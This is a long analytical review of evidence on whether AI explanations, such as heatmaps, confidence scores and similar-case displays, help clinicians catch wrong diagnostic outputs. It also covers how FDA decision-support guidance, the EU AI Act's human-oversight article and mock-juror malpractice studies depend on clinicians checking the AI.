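Most studies of explanations measure what clinicians think of them. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the 51 studies in their review by what each explicitly measured and whether the result favoured explanations. "Safety" in the table means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

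| What researchers measured | Studies | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The contrast between trust and safety rests on only six studies of safety. Two had favourable results, both with displays designed to counter overreliance rather than ordinary heatmaps. Two others found that explanations made safety worse, one found no effect and one was mixed. If these six were a random sample of possible experiments, the true share with a favourable safety result could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Preventing uncritical acceptance of errors is a main justification for explanations, but 40 of the 51 studies did not address it even indirectly.

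Counting favourable results also means counting every rise in trust as an improvement. If an explanation raises doctors' trust in right and wrong outputs equally, they will accept more of both, as lay people did with written explanations in Xu and colleagues' skin cancer experiment. This would look like a success in a study that measured only trust.

Many of the studies are weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated each one against five quality criteria suited to its design. Meeting four or five meant a low risk of bias, three a moderate risk, and two or fewer a high risk. They then adjusted the ratings for size:

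- Studies with fewer than 10 clinicians were rated high risk, whatever their quality.
- Studies with 10 to 19 clinicians were rated moderate risk.
- Studies with 20 or more kept their original rating.

They report 31 studies at high risk, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk, a total of 52, although they included only 51. The median study had 10 clinicians, and some had only one.

The size rule conflates bias, which tends to make a result wrong however many people take part, with the imprecision of a small sample, which may make the result too high or too low. Under this rule, a careful experiment in which nine radiologists each read 200 scans would count as high risk, while a poorly worded questionnaire with 20 respondents might not. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Small samples are still a good reason for caution here, because a few enthusiastic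 colleagues of the developers can easily produce a favourable average.

Even the studies with a low risk of bias often measured opinions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understanding, but it did not test their diagnoses. Another compared 27 eye specialists' perceived understanding with their actual understanding and found that many overestimated how much they understood.

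### Agreement with wrong predictions

One of the two unfavourable safety results comes from Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* They asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five of them emergency specialists, to review COVID-19 patients for whom an AI had predicted either hospital admission or care at home. Each clinician saw ten patients, and the prediction was wrong for five. The AI used a table of symptoms, laboratory values and X-ray measurements, so the explanations were not heatmaps. For each patient, the clinicians were shown a SHAP bar chart, a small decision tree, and a diagram of how the variables in a second model were related.

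The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Ud Din and colleagues report this as 86% agreement with deliberately misclassified cases, but it covers right and wrong predictions together. The ten clinicians each answered for ten patients, which gave 50 answers on right predictions and 50 on wrong ones. Even if all 50 answers on right predictions were among the 86 agreements, the clinicians agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%.

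The same average could therefore reflect different abilities to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The clinicians may have accepted every right prediction and 72% of the wrong ones, which would show some ability, or 86% of each, which would show none. Either way, they rejected at most 28% of the wrong predictions.

There are several reasons not to blame the explanations for this:

- **No comparison.** All the clinicians saw explanations, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed without them.
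- **The definition of "wrong".** A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. Some of those decisions may have depended on how many beds were free, and a clinician who agreed with the AI could have been right.
- **The order of cases.** The five right predictions always came first, which may have built up trust before the errors appeared.
- **Hard cases.** Interviews suggested that the patients with wrong predictions were more difficult to classify.

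Two of the clinicians thought aloud while they worked. One spent more time on the data of patients whose predictions were wrong, so he may have noticed something unusual, but both still agreed with 90% of the predictions. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each decision tree, although talking probably slowed them down. SHAP was the most popular format, but emergency specialists preferred it less often (44% of cases) than infectious disease specialists did (72%). The emergency physician who thought aloud liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

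The clinicians' stated attitudes were a poor guide to their answers. Two had expressed scepticism about AI beforehand, yet each agreed with 90% of its predictions, slightly more than average. Two people are too few to generalise from, but they show that a doctor can sincerely claim to be sceptical of AI and still accept most of its recommendations.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, tested explanations of chest X-rays on 33 people, whom they call physicians although 15% were medical students. Participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and a version with no explanation, from 1 to 5. For each kind, they also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis.

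| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the heatmap below no explanation in three of the four columns. Kayser and colleagues' participants also ranked heatmaps slightly below no explanation. The high marks heatmaps receive in some other surveys may therefore depend on what people compare them with. A clinician who sees only a heatmap may like it well enough, but prefer a plain box when one is available.

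Wagner and Schlippe report that half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses across all the methods. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but errors were also common with the box and report, the display participants liked best, where 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each display was tested with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so the differences between displays may come from the particular X-rays. The overall result is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a single image, but it comes from a questionnaire, in which participants had no patient to examine and no reason to fear the consequences of an error.

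### What clinicians want from an explanation

In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. But clinicians often rank other things above explanations when given the choice. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, combined interviews with a questionnaire for 41 healthcare professionals, who ranked clinical validation and the risk of biased algorithms above explainability as influences on their trust. They still wanted explanations as a work tool. Their ranking is sensible because validation shows how often a system is right, while computational tests suggest that a heatmap seldom shows whether a particular output is right.

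Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar attitude in interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewees saw a prototype that predicted which patients would deteriorate and listed the three main reasons for each alert. They were not greatly concerned when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, provided that the alert was accurate. For one patient, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's reasons did.

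On a real ward, however, nurses and doctors don't yet know whether an alert is accurate, and the explanation is supposed to help them find out. All the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the interviewees never had to decide whether conflicting reasons were a sign of error. Their indifference makes sense if they would respond to an alert by going to examine the patient. They would then need the alert only to identify the right patient, and would check its accuracy through the examination.

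The interviewees also expected explanations to matter most when a tool is new or a case is complex, and less as staff learn how reliable the tool is. Seven said explanations could help when they were overloaded or prompt a safety check. None had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so these were predictions about their own behaviour. Use of SHAKED declined over four weeks, which suggests that such predictions may overestimate what busy staff will open.

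### What doctors can and cannot report about themselves

Clinicians' stated trust in AI is partly related to how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance. That corresponds to a correlation of up to about 0.49, which is substantial for a questionnaire, but most of the variation had other sources. The dermatologists with the most extreme levels of trust also tended to rely on the AI too much or too little. A doctor's stated trust therefore does not show whether they trust the system in the right cases.

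Doctors are reliable sources on some questions, such as whether an overlay arrived before they signed the report, whether false alarms annoy them, and whether they fear a lawsuit if they override the software. Researchers could hardly learn these things any other way, and a hospital that ignored them would probably buy a tool that nobody used.

Clinicians cannot report an error they did not notice. Only four of the 65 teleradiologists said they looked less thoroughly after a negative AI result. The true number could be that low, but a radiologist whose attention has slipped slightly may not know it. A physician who inserts a needless drain because of a false red patch on a heatmap may remember the patch as helpful, especially if the patient's breathing improves for another reason. Self-reports also failed to match attention in Nagendran and colleagues' simulation, where the explanations physicians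 rated most useful were not the ones they looked at most.

A working hospital could measure the errors directly. It could record the physician's reading before and after the AI output appears, show the heatmap for a random half of the X-rays, and compare both readings with the diagnosis that later tests confirm. If the AI were wrong on 20% of X-rays, and physicians caught half of its errors without a heatmap and 60% with one, detecting the difference reliably would take about 770 wrong outputs, or some 3,850 X-rays. This estimate comes from a standard calculation that treats every reading as independent. The two California departments analysed almost half that many X-rays in the study period alone. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of X-rays, they would need about 38,500.

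## Tests of designs meant to make checking quicker or better

A heatmap marks part of an X-ray but gives the physician nothing to compare it with. Researchers have tried adding similar images, evidence for the opposite diagnosis, or the AI's past error rate. They have also tried changing when the AI output appears. In an emergency, a design has to work within the seconds available. Ideally, it should also help when the AI has missed a finding, so the image has no mark.

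### Comparing the X-ray with labelled examples

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians an AI diagnosis next to four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as having the same diagnosis. If the label is "pneumothorax", the physician sees four confirmed cases and judges whether the patient's X-ray looks like them.

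The 69 participants were 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from internal medicine, anaesthesiology, surgery and emergency medicine. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, and chose from 14 possible answers. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All X-rays |
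|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and labelled examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues describe about 70% as the highest overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the X-rays on which the AI was right. Adding examples to the AI diagnosis appeared to raise accuracy by five points on those X-rays and not at all on the others. Each percentage has a margin of error of 12 points or more, so the five-point gain could be due to chance.

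Wrong advice did not make the physicians less accurate than they were without AI. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the physicians relied on their own expertise instead. But the X-rays that the AI got wrong were also hard for the physicians, who diagnosed only about a quarter of them correctly without help, so there was little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy.

The most promising result is that physicians who were unsure of their answer were right about 30% of the time with the examples, compared with 15% with the AI diagnosis alone and 10% with a heatmap. But physicians gave only 207 answers with each display, and they were unsure of just a fraction of those.

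The four examples are also all true pneumothoraces, so they show a physician what the condition looks like but not how a skin fold can resemble it. If the AI misses a pneumothorax and reports a normal lung, nothing would prompt the software to retrieve one for comparison. The researchers did not measure how long the comparison took.

### Similar cases for and against

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) addressed the one-sidedness by leaving out the AI's answer. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures on 18 X-rays of the spine. After a doctor recorded a diagnosis, the software retrieved three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's diagnosis and one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

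| First answer | Final answer | Number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Errors fell from 61 to 55, a change that could easily be due to chance. The study also reports that the system helped specialists avoid one potential mistake in every six diagnoses. This cannot be right, because at that rate the ten specialists would have avoided 30 mistakes in their 180 diagnoses, but all 16 doctors together corrected only 11. The figure of six comes from a formula that converts a statistical effect size into a number of decisions, not from a count of corrected errors.

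Six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did, yet the residents rated the retrieved cases as more useful. These cases could also mislead. For one patient with a fracture hard to see on X-ray, the closest matches were patients without a fracture.

This design could help doctors catch a missed finding, because a doctor who answers "no fracture" always sees a similar X-ray that shows one. But it is slow. Cabitza and colleagues report that residents took four minutes (15%) longer than specialists, which implies that specialists spent about 27 minutes on the task, or 90 seconds per X-ray, including both answers and the ratings.

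*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, the study with emergency medicine providers, describes a similar shift from recommendations to "information-driven support", in which software would gather the information a doctor needs to test a diagnosis. According to the paper, this might avoid overreliance because there is no recommendation to follow.

### Opposing heatmaps

The same research group then replaced the similar cases with two heatmaps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting its absence. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, then saw both maps and could change their answers. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) reports that accuracy was no worse overall than without support and improved significantly among experienced clinicians. Less experienced clinicians did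 not improve significantly, perhaps because comparing two explanations took too much effort.

The experiment had no group that simply looked at the X-ray again, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The doctors received no advice, so the experiment also does not show whether opposing maps help them resist wrong advice. A map supporting "no fracture", like a map for "normal", has no particular location to mark.

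Fregosi plans to compare opposing explanations with a single recommendation that is right 80% of the time, and expects the single recommendation to produce higher accuracy. The opposing explanations are meant to make doctors feel more responsible for the decision. That could matter for a doctor's skills over many years, but it is a weak reason to give an emergency physician two maps to compare.

### Parts of earlier images

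A prototype-based model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, and the matching parts serve as its explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of this kind that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor judged 65 images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with both its estimate and its explanation.

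The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement over the estimate alone. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. With the explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate whether or not they saw explanations. Some clinicians became more accurate with the explanations, and others became less accurate.

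Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could detect only very strong predictors. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. In the simulated intensive care study, by contrast, ratings of usefulness did not match where physicians looked. A hospital could perhaps let its staff try such explanations and turn them off for those who find them unhelpful.

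The explanations added little time. Clinicians averaged 19.6 seconds per image with them and 17.2 seconds with the estimate alone. But the clinicians had no training in estimating age by eye, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model. The task also always has an answer to explain, so it doesn't test findings that an AI misses.

### Giving an answer before seeing the AI's

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice in 2021. Lay people followed wrong advice less often when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the designs that reduced overreliance to be the most frustrating or cumbersome.

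In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI output together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing it.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, even though disagreement is a good reason to seek one. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, some of their independence did harm. For critical or life-threatening findings, answering first made little difference to the AI's influence. This suggests that requiring an initial answer may have less effect in an emergency than on routine findings.

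The evidence from human medicine is not encouraging either:

- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.
- In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who worked with an AI system while diagnosing did as well as those who saw its output afterwards, and sometimes better.

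Requiring people to answer first does not always take more time. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase, perhaps because the radiologists had to go through all 33 findings either way. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien patients, lay people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per patient when they had to answer first.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) recommends using forcing only when the AI does not show high confidence. This would save time but would not protect doctors from errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

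Forcing physicians to answer before they see the AI's marks has an important advantage for missed findings. They must search the whole X-ray before learning that the AI has marked nothing, so the absence of marks cannot lead them to skip the search. The search is still no better than an unaided one.

### The AI's record on similar cases

Other designs give the doctor a number to read instead of more images to examine. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing physicians how well an AI system has performed on past cases like the current one. The recommendation is based on an experiment with 272 participants and five conditions. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the same number of participants and conditions, and the two papers share several authors. The participants in the 2025 experiment were US adults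 recruited online, who judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year.

Behzad and colleagues produced the record by training a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Participants then saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Each participant made 40 judgements, and the AI was wrong on eight of them.

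| Display | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI answer | 79.0% |
| AI answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| AI answer, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Showing the AI's confidence score or its record on similar cases improved results significantly compared with no AI, but showing its overall accuracy did not. Even the best group got only about one more judgement right out of 40 than someone who copied every AI answer, who would have scored 80%. The confidence score did at least as well as the more elaborate record.

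The researchers chose the eight wrong answers so that both signals were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI answer, participants who saw either signal followed the first four wrong answers less often and the other four more often. When the AI was wrong but confident, Behzad and colleagues found that the record had only a slight advantage over the confidence score, and it was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* still describes the record as especially valuable in those cases.

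Fregosi describes a similar result from another experiment, in which well-calibrated confidence scores improved decisions and miscalibrated ones led people to follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Confidence scores detected errors better than heatmaps did in the computational tests, but these results limit how much they can help patients. They reduce the number of errors that reach the doctor unnoticed, but make the remaining errors more convincing.

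A line such as "right in 16 of 20 similar X-rays" takes only a few seconds to read, but 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 56% to 94%. A hospital would need many confirmed cases in each group to get a useful estimate. The record could also cover negative results. If the software often misses pneumothoraces in patients who are lying down, a warning could prompt the physician to search an unmarked X-ray more carefully.

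*Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues for replacing conventional explanations with this kind of information and relevant reference cases. The argument is persuasive, but it still needs evidence that clinicians use the numbers better than they use heatmaps.

### Withholding doubtful answers

An AI system can also abstain, giving no answer when a case is too complex or too different from its training data. The physician then has no answer to check, but choosing when the system should abstain is difficult.

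The system can use the break-even rate from the respiratory failure experiment, which was about 33% for AI with heatmaps, as a cutoff and withhold any output more likely than that to be wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system withholds 150 outputs, of which 60 are wrong. Based on Jabbour and colleagues' figures, clinicians would avoid a 9.1-percentage-point loss in diagnostic accuracy for 60 patients and give up a 4.4-point gain for the other 90. They would make about 1.5 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients (60 × 0.091 − 90 × 0.044). The benefit is small because 60% of the withheld outputs are right.

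The benefit in practice could be larger or smaller. Jabbour and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, and the cases on which an AI abstains may also be unusually hard for doctors. Abstention can prevent only those errors that come from predictions the system flags as uncertain.

The display has to make it obvious when the software abstains. If the software leaves an X-ray unmarked both when it finds nothing and when it gives no answer, the physician may mistake an unassessed lung for a healthy one. A message such as "not assessed" would prevent this and take almost no time to read.

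### Monitoring errors centrally

A hospital can also look for errors across many patients, away from the bedside. Staff compare the AI outputs with later scans and final diagnoses, then restrict or switch off the software if it performs badly. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for this general approach in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations added afterwards.

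Five radiology societies note in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

A central team can detect patterns that no single physician could. Suppose 10% of pneumothorax flags are normally wrong, and a new X-ray machine raises this to 20%. Among 100 flags, the team would normally expect about 4 to 16 wrong ones, so 20 would stand out. A physician who saw only five of those flags would probably see one wrong flag, which would not seem unusual.

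The team can find missed diagnoses if it also reviews X-rays that the software left unmarked. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 flagged almost none of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs. An audit would quickly reveal such a failure, while a physician at the bedside would see only a series of unmarked images.

But at five pneumothorax flags a week, the hospital would need 20 weeks to collect 100 for monitoring, and by then about ten more patients would have received a wrong flag. Monitoring protects future patients from a system that fails repeatedly, but the physician can't use it to determine whether the label is wrong for the man who became short of breath after a fall. For that, the physician still has to examine him and read the X-ray.

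### Simpler displays or added friction

The table compares the designs that researchers tested with users on the points that matter most in an emergency.

| Design | Extra work for the physician | If the AI misses a finding | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Compare four images | Little help | Physicians, some from emergency medicine |
| Similar cases for and against | Answer twice and compare three images | Could help | Orthopaedic doctors |
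| Opposing heatmaps | Answer twice and compare two maps | Could help | Spine surgeons and radiologists |
| Parts of earlier images | About 2 seconds | Not tested | Mostly sonographers |
| Own answer first | From no measurable time to 14 seconds | Ensures an independent search | Veterinary radiologists and lay people |
| Record on similar cases | Read one or two numbers | Could help if it includes missed findings | Lay people |

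The case for simpler displays is that busy doctors will use them. According to the cost-benefit account of checking, doctors drop the slowest checks first when a patient cannot wait. More elaborate displays have also shown little benefit for the extra time they take. Labelled examples did not make physicians more accurate when the AI was wrong, and showing the AI's record on similar cases worked no better than showing a plain confidence score. A hospital could reasonably show a label, a box around the finding and a well-calibrated confidence level, and put the effort it saves into central monitoring.

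One reason to add friction is that simple displays make some errors worse. A confidence score comes from the same system that made the mistake, and it can be high when the answer is wrong. The physician's own reading is separate evidence only if it is finished before the AI output can influence it. Friction ensures that it is, but also leads physicians to disagree more often with correct advice. It therefore makes the most sense for physicians who are nearly as accurate as the AI, and the least for inexperienced ones who would often be wrong on their own.

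The two approaches can be combined, because the physician can often read the X-ray while the software is processing it. The California pneumonia software took four minutes to produce a map. In that time, the man's physician could look for the edge of the lung and record "pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax" or "unsure" with one click. If the AI label then differed from this answer, the physician would know which question to settle before inserting a drain. If the man's condition worsened before the label appeared, the physician would have to act without it, and the software should not delay treatment by requiring the physician to record an answer first.

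## What regulators and courts assume about the clinician's check

US law exempts some medical software from device regulation if clinicians can review its advice for themselves, and EU law requires the makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it. When a patient sues, a court may have to decide whether a doctor acted reasonably in following or rejecting an AI output. The rules rely on people checking the AI's output, but in experiments these checks often failed, even when participants had no time limit.

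### The independent-review test in the United States

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions. To qualify, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing
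2. display or analyse medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement
4. let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software

An AI system that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a regulated device no matter how well it explains its output. The fourth condition matters for tools that work from the patient's record, such as one that lists treatments for kidney failure.

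For these tools, FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and its clinical validation, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the review condition, partly because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced the advice. A chart of variables could supply this information, but such charts did not clearly change intensive care doctors' decisions in experiments by Nagendran's and Sivaraman's groups. A maker can meet the condition by making review possible, without showing that clinicians who review the advice find errors, although FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability.

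The third condition also rests on a doubtful assumption. The FDA generally treats a list of options as support for the doctor's judgement and a single specific diagnosis as a directive, though it allows some leeway when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, when GPT-4 was wrong, a list misled them more than a single answer did.

### Decisions that cannot wait

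Under the third condition of FDA's 2022 guidance, software did not qualify if its maker intended it to support time-critical decisions, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. On 6 January 2026, FDA moved urgency to the fourth condition, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. The National Law Review pointed out that some of the old wording remained under the third condition, and FDA corrected this in the current version, dated 29 January.

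FDA now says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision, such as an alert for stroke or sepsis, fails the fourth condition because the professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. FDA therefore assumes that clinicians probably cannot verify AI advice in an emergency. It regulates the software as a device rather than banning it.

Covington notes that FDA has still not defined "time-critical". One of the guidance's examples is a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which is far longer than an emergency physician usually has. Another example is a tool that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms and history. FDA does not intend to regulate this tool as a device, but if the patient might be in septic shock and needed antibiotics within an hour, the same recommendation would presumably count as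 time-critical.

The FDA also states that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. Limited evidence supports this. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure increased overreliance among lay participants when they saw the AI's answer first. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts gave the AI slightly more weight under a countdown, but wrong advice did not make them reverse more of their correct judgements than it did without one.

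The assumption about decisions that can wait is harder to defend. In its examples of exempt software, FDA expects the professional to have enough time and training to understand the basis of the advice, but these may not be enough. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' experiment had no need to hurry, yet heatmaps helped them correct very few of the errors they shared with the AI. In the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians, those without AI chose the best treatment less than half the time, so many would have had trouble recognising a wrong recommendation even if they had seen its full basis.

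Regulated devices still depend on the clinician. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, for example, the clinical user makes the diagnostic and patient management decisions. But FDA does not accept the clinician's check as a substitute for its own review. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology AI from premarket review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists, by looking at the images or through routine testing, readily detect changes in such software that could affect safety.

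According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, FDA replied that a misdiagnosis may harm a patient before anyone knows whether the reader or the software was right. In screening mammography, a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. This agrees with Novak and colleagues' reader study of emergency head scans, in which readers accepted many of the software's false marks even though they could see the original images. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that FDA also cited the limitations of monitoring a device after it goes on sale. Central monitoring therefore cannot simply replace testing beforehand.

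### Triage software and marks on the image

Radiological triage software alerts clinicians to images that may need urgent review. The federal rule for this software, section 892.2080, bars it from marking the original image or otherwise pointing the user to one part of it, according to the text on FindLaw. The software also does not remove any image from the reading queue, and clinicians continue to follow the standard of care for every case. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still lists the section.

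This restriction applies only to this category of device. A maker can sell software that marks a suspected pneumothorax, but must market it as detection or diagnosis software. For the man who became short of breath after a fall, a triage tool could move his X-ray to the top of the list, but software that showed the red patch on his lung would need a different kind of clearance.

Without a heatmap, the physician has to search the whole image, which is slower but keeps a badly placed highlight from drawing attention to the wrong spot. The alert itself still influences the physician. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI ratings made clinicians much less accurate even without a heatmap.

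The rule requires makers to test the software's accuracy and show that it triages effectively, for example by reducing the time until a clinician reviews an urgent image. It does not require them to test whether clinicians overrule false alerts. The safeguard is the clinician's ordinary reading of the image, which the rule treats as unaffected by the software. Savage and colleagues' hospital study casts some doubt on this. After pop-up alerts were introduced, radiologists wrongly reported bleeding on slightly more scans, though the alerts may not have been the cause.

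### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Its rule on human oversight is Article 14. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

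- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A heatmap would presumably count as an interpretation tool under Article 14. The article covers the doctor's interpretation and override, but it does not require the tool to represent the model faithfully or reveal its errors. A hospital could therefore have a heatmap, a trained doctor and an override button and still let most wrong outputs through.

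Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection against it. The two clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' experiment who had expressed scepticism about AI still agreed with it slightly more often than average. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In an emergency department, the context includes interruptions and a full waiting room, which a software maker does not control.

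The hospital has its own duties. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a check but requires oversight measures to suit the system's "context of use". A regulator could reasonably apply that phrase to a department where physicians have only seconds to look at each output.

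The European Commission's text is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require this for medical AI. A second doctor is often unavailable at night, and two doctors who have seen the same label may make the same mistake.

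These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set the start date at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among these products. The Act will cover systems on the market before that date only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A heatmap tool that a private hospital installs in early 2028 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years.

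The duties may change before 2028. The European Union's regulation allows the Commission to limit some of them where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* also describes a pending proposal to make the medical device regulations the main framework for these products.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

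*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) reports that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. The article's main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

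Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and lung cancer in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one without AI and four that varied what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. The table gives the available results for the brain bleed.

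| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI had detected the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. If the five groups were the same size, each had about 260 people. With groups that large, the increase from 56% to 72.9% is too big to be due to chance, but the fall from 56% to 50% could be.

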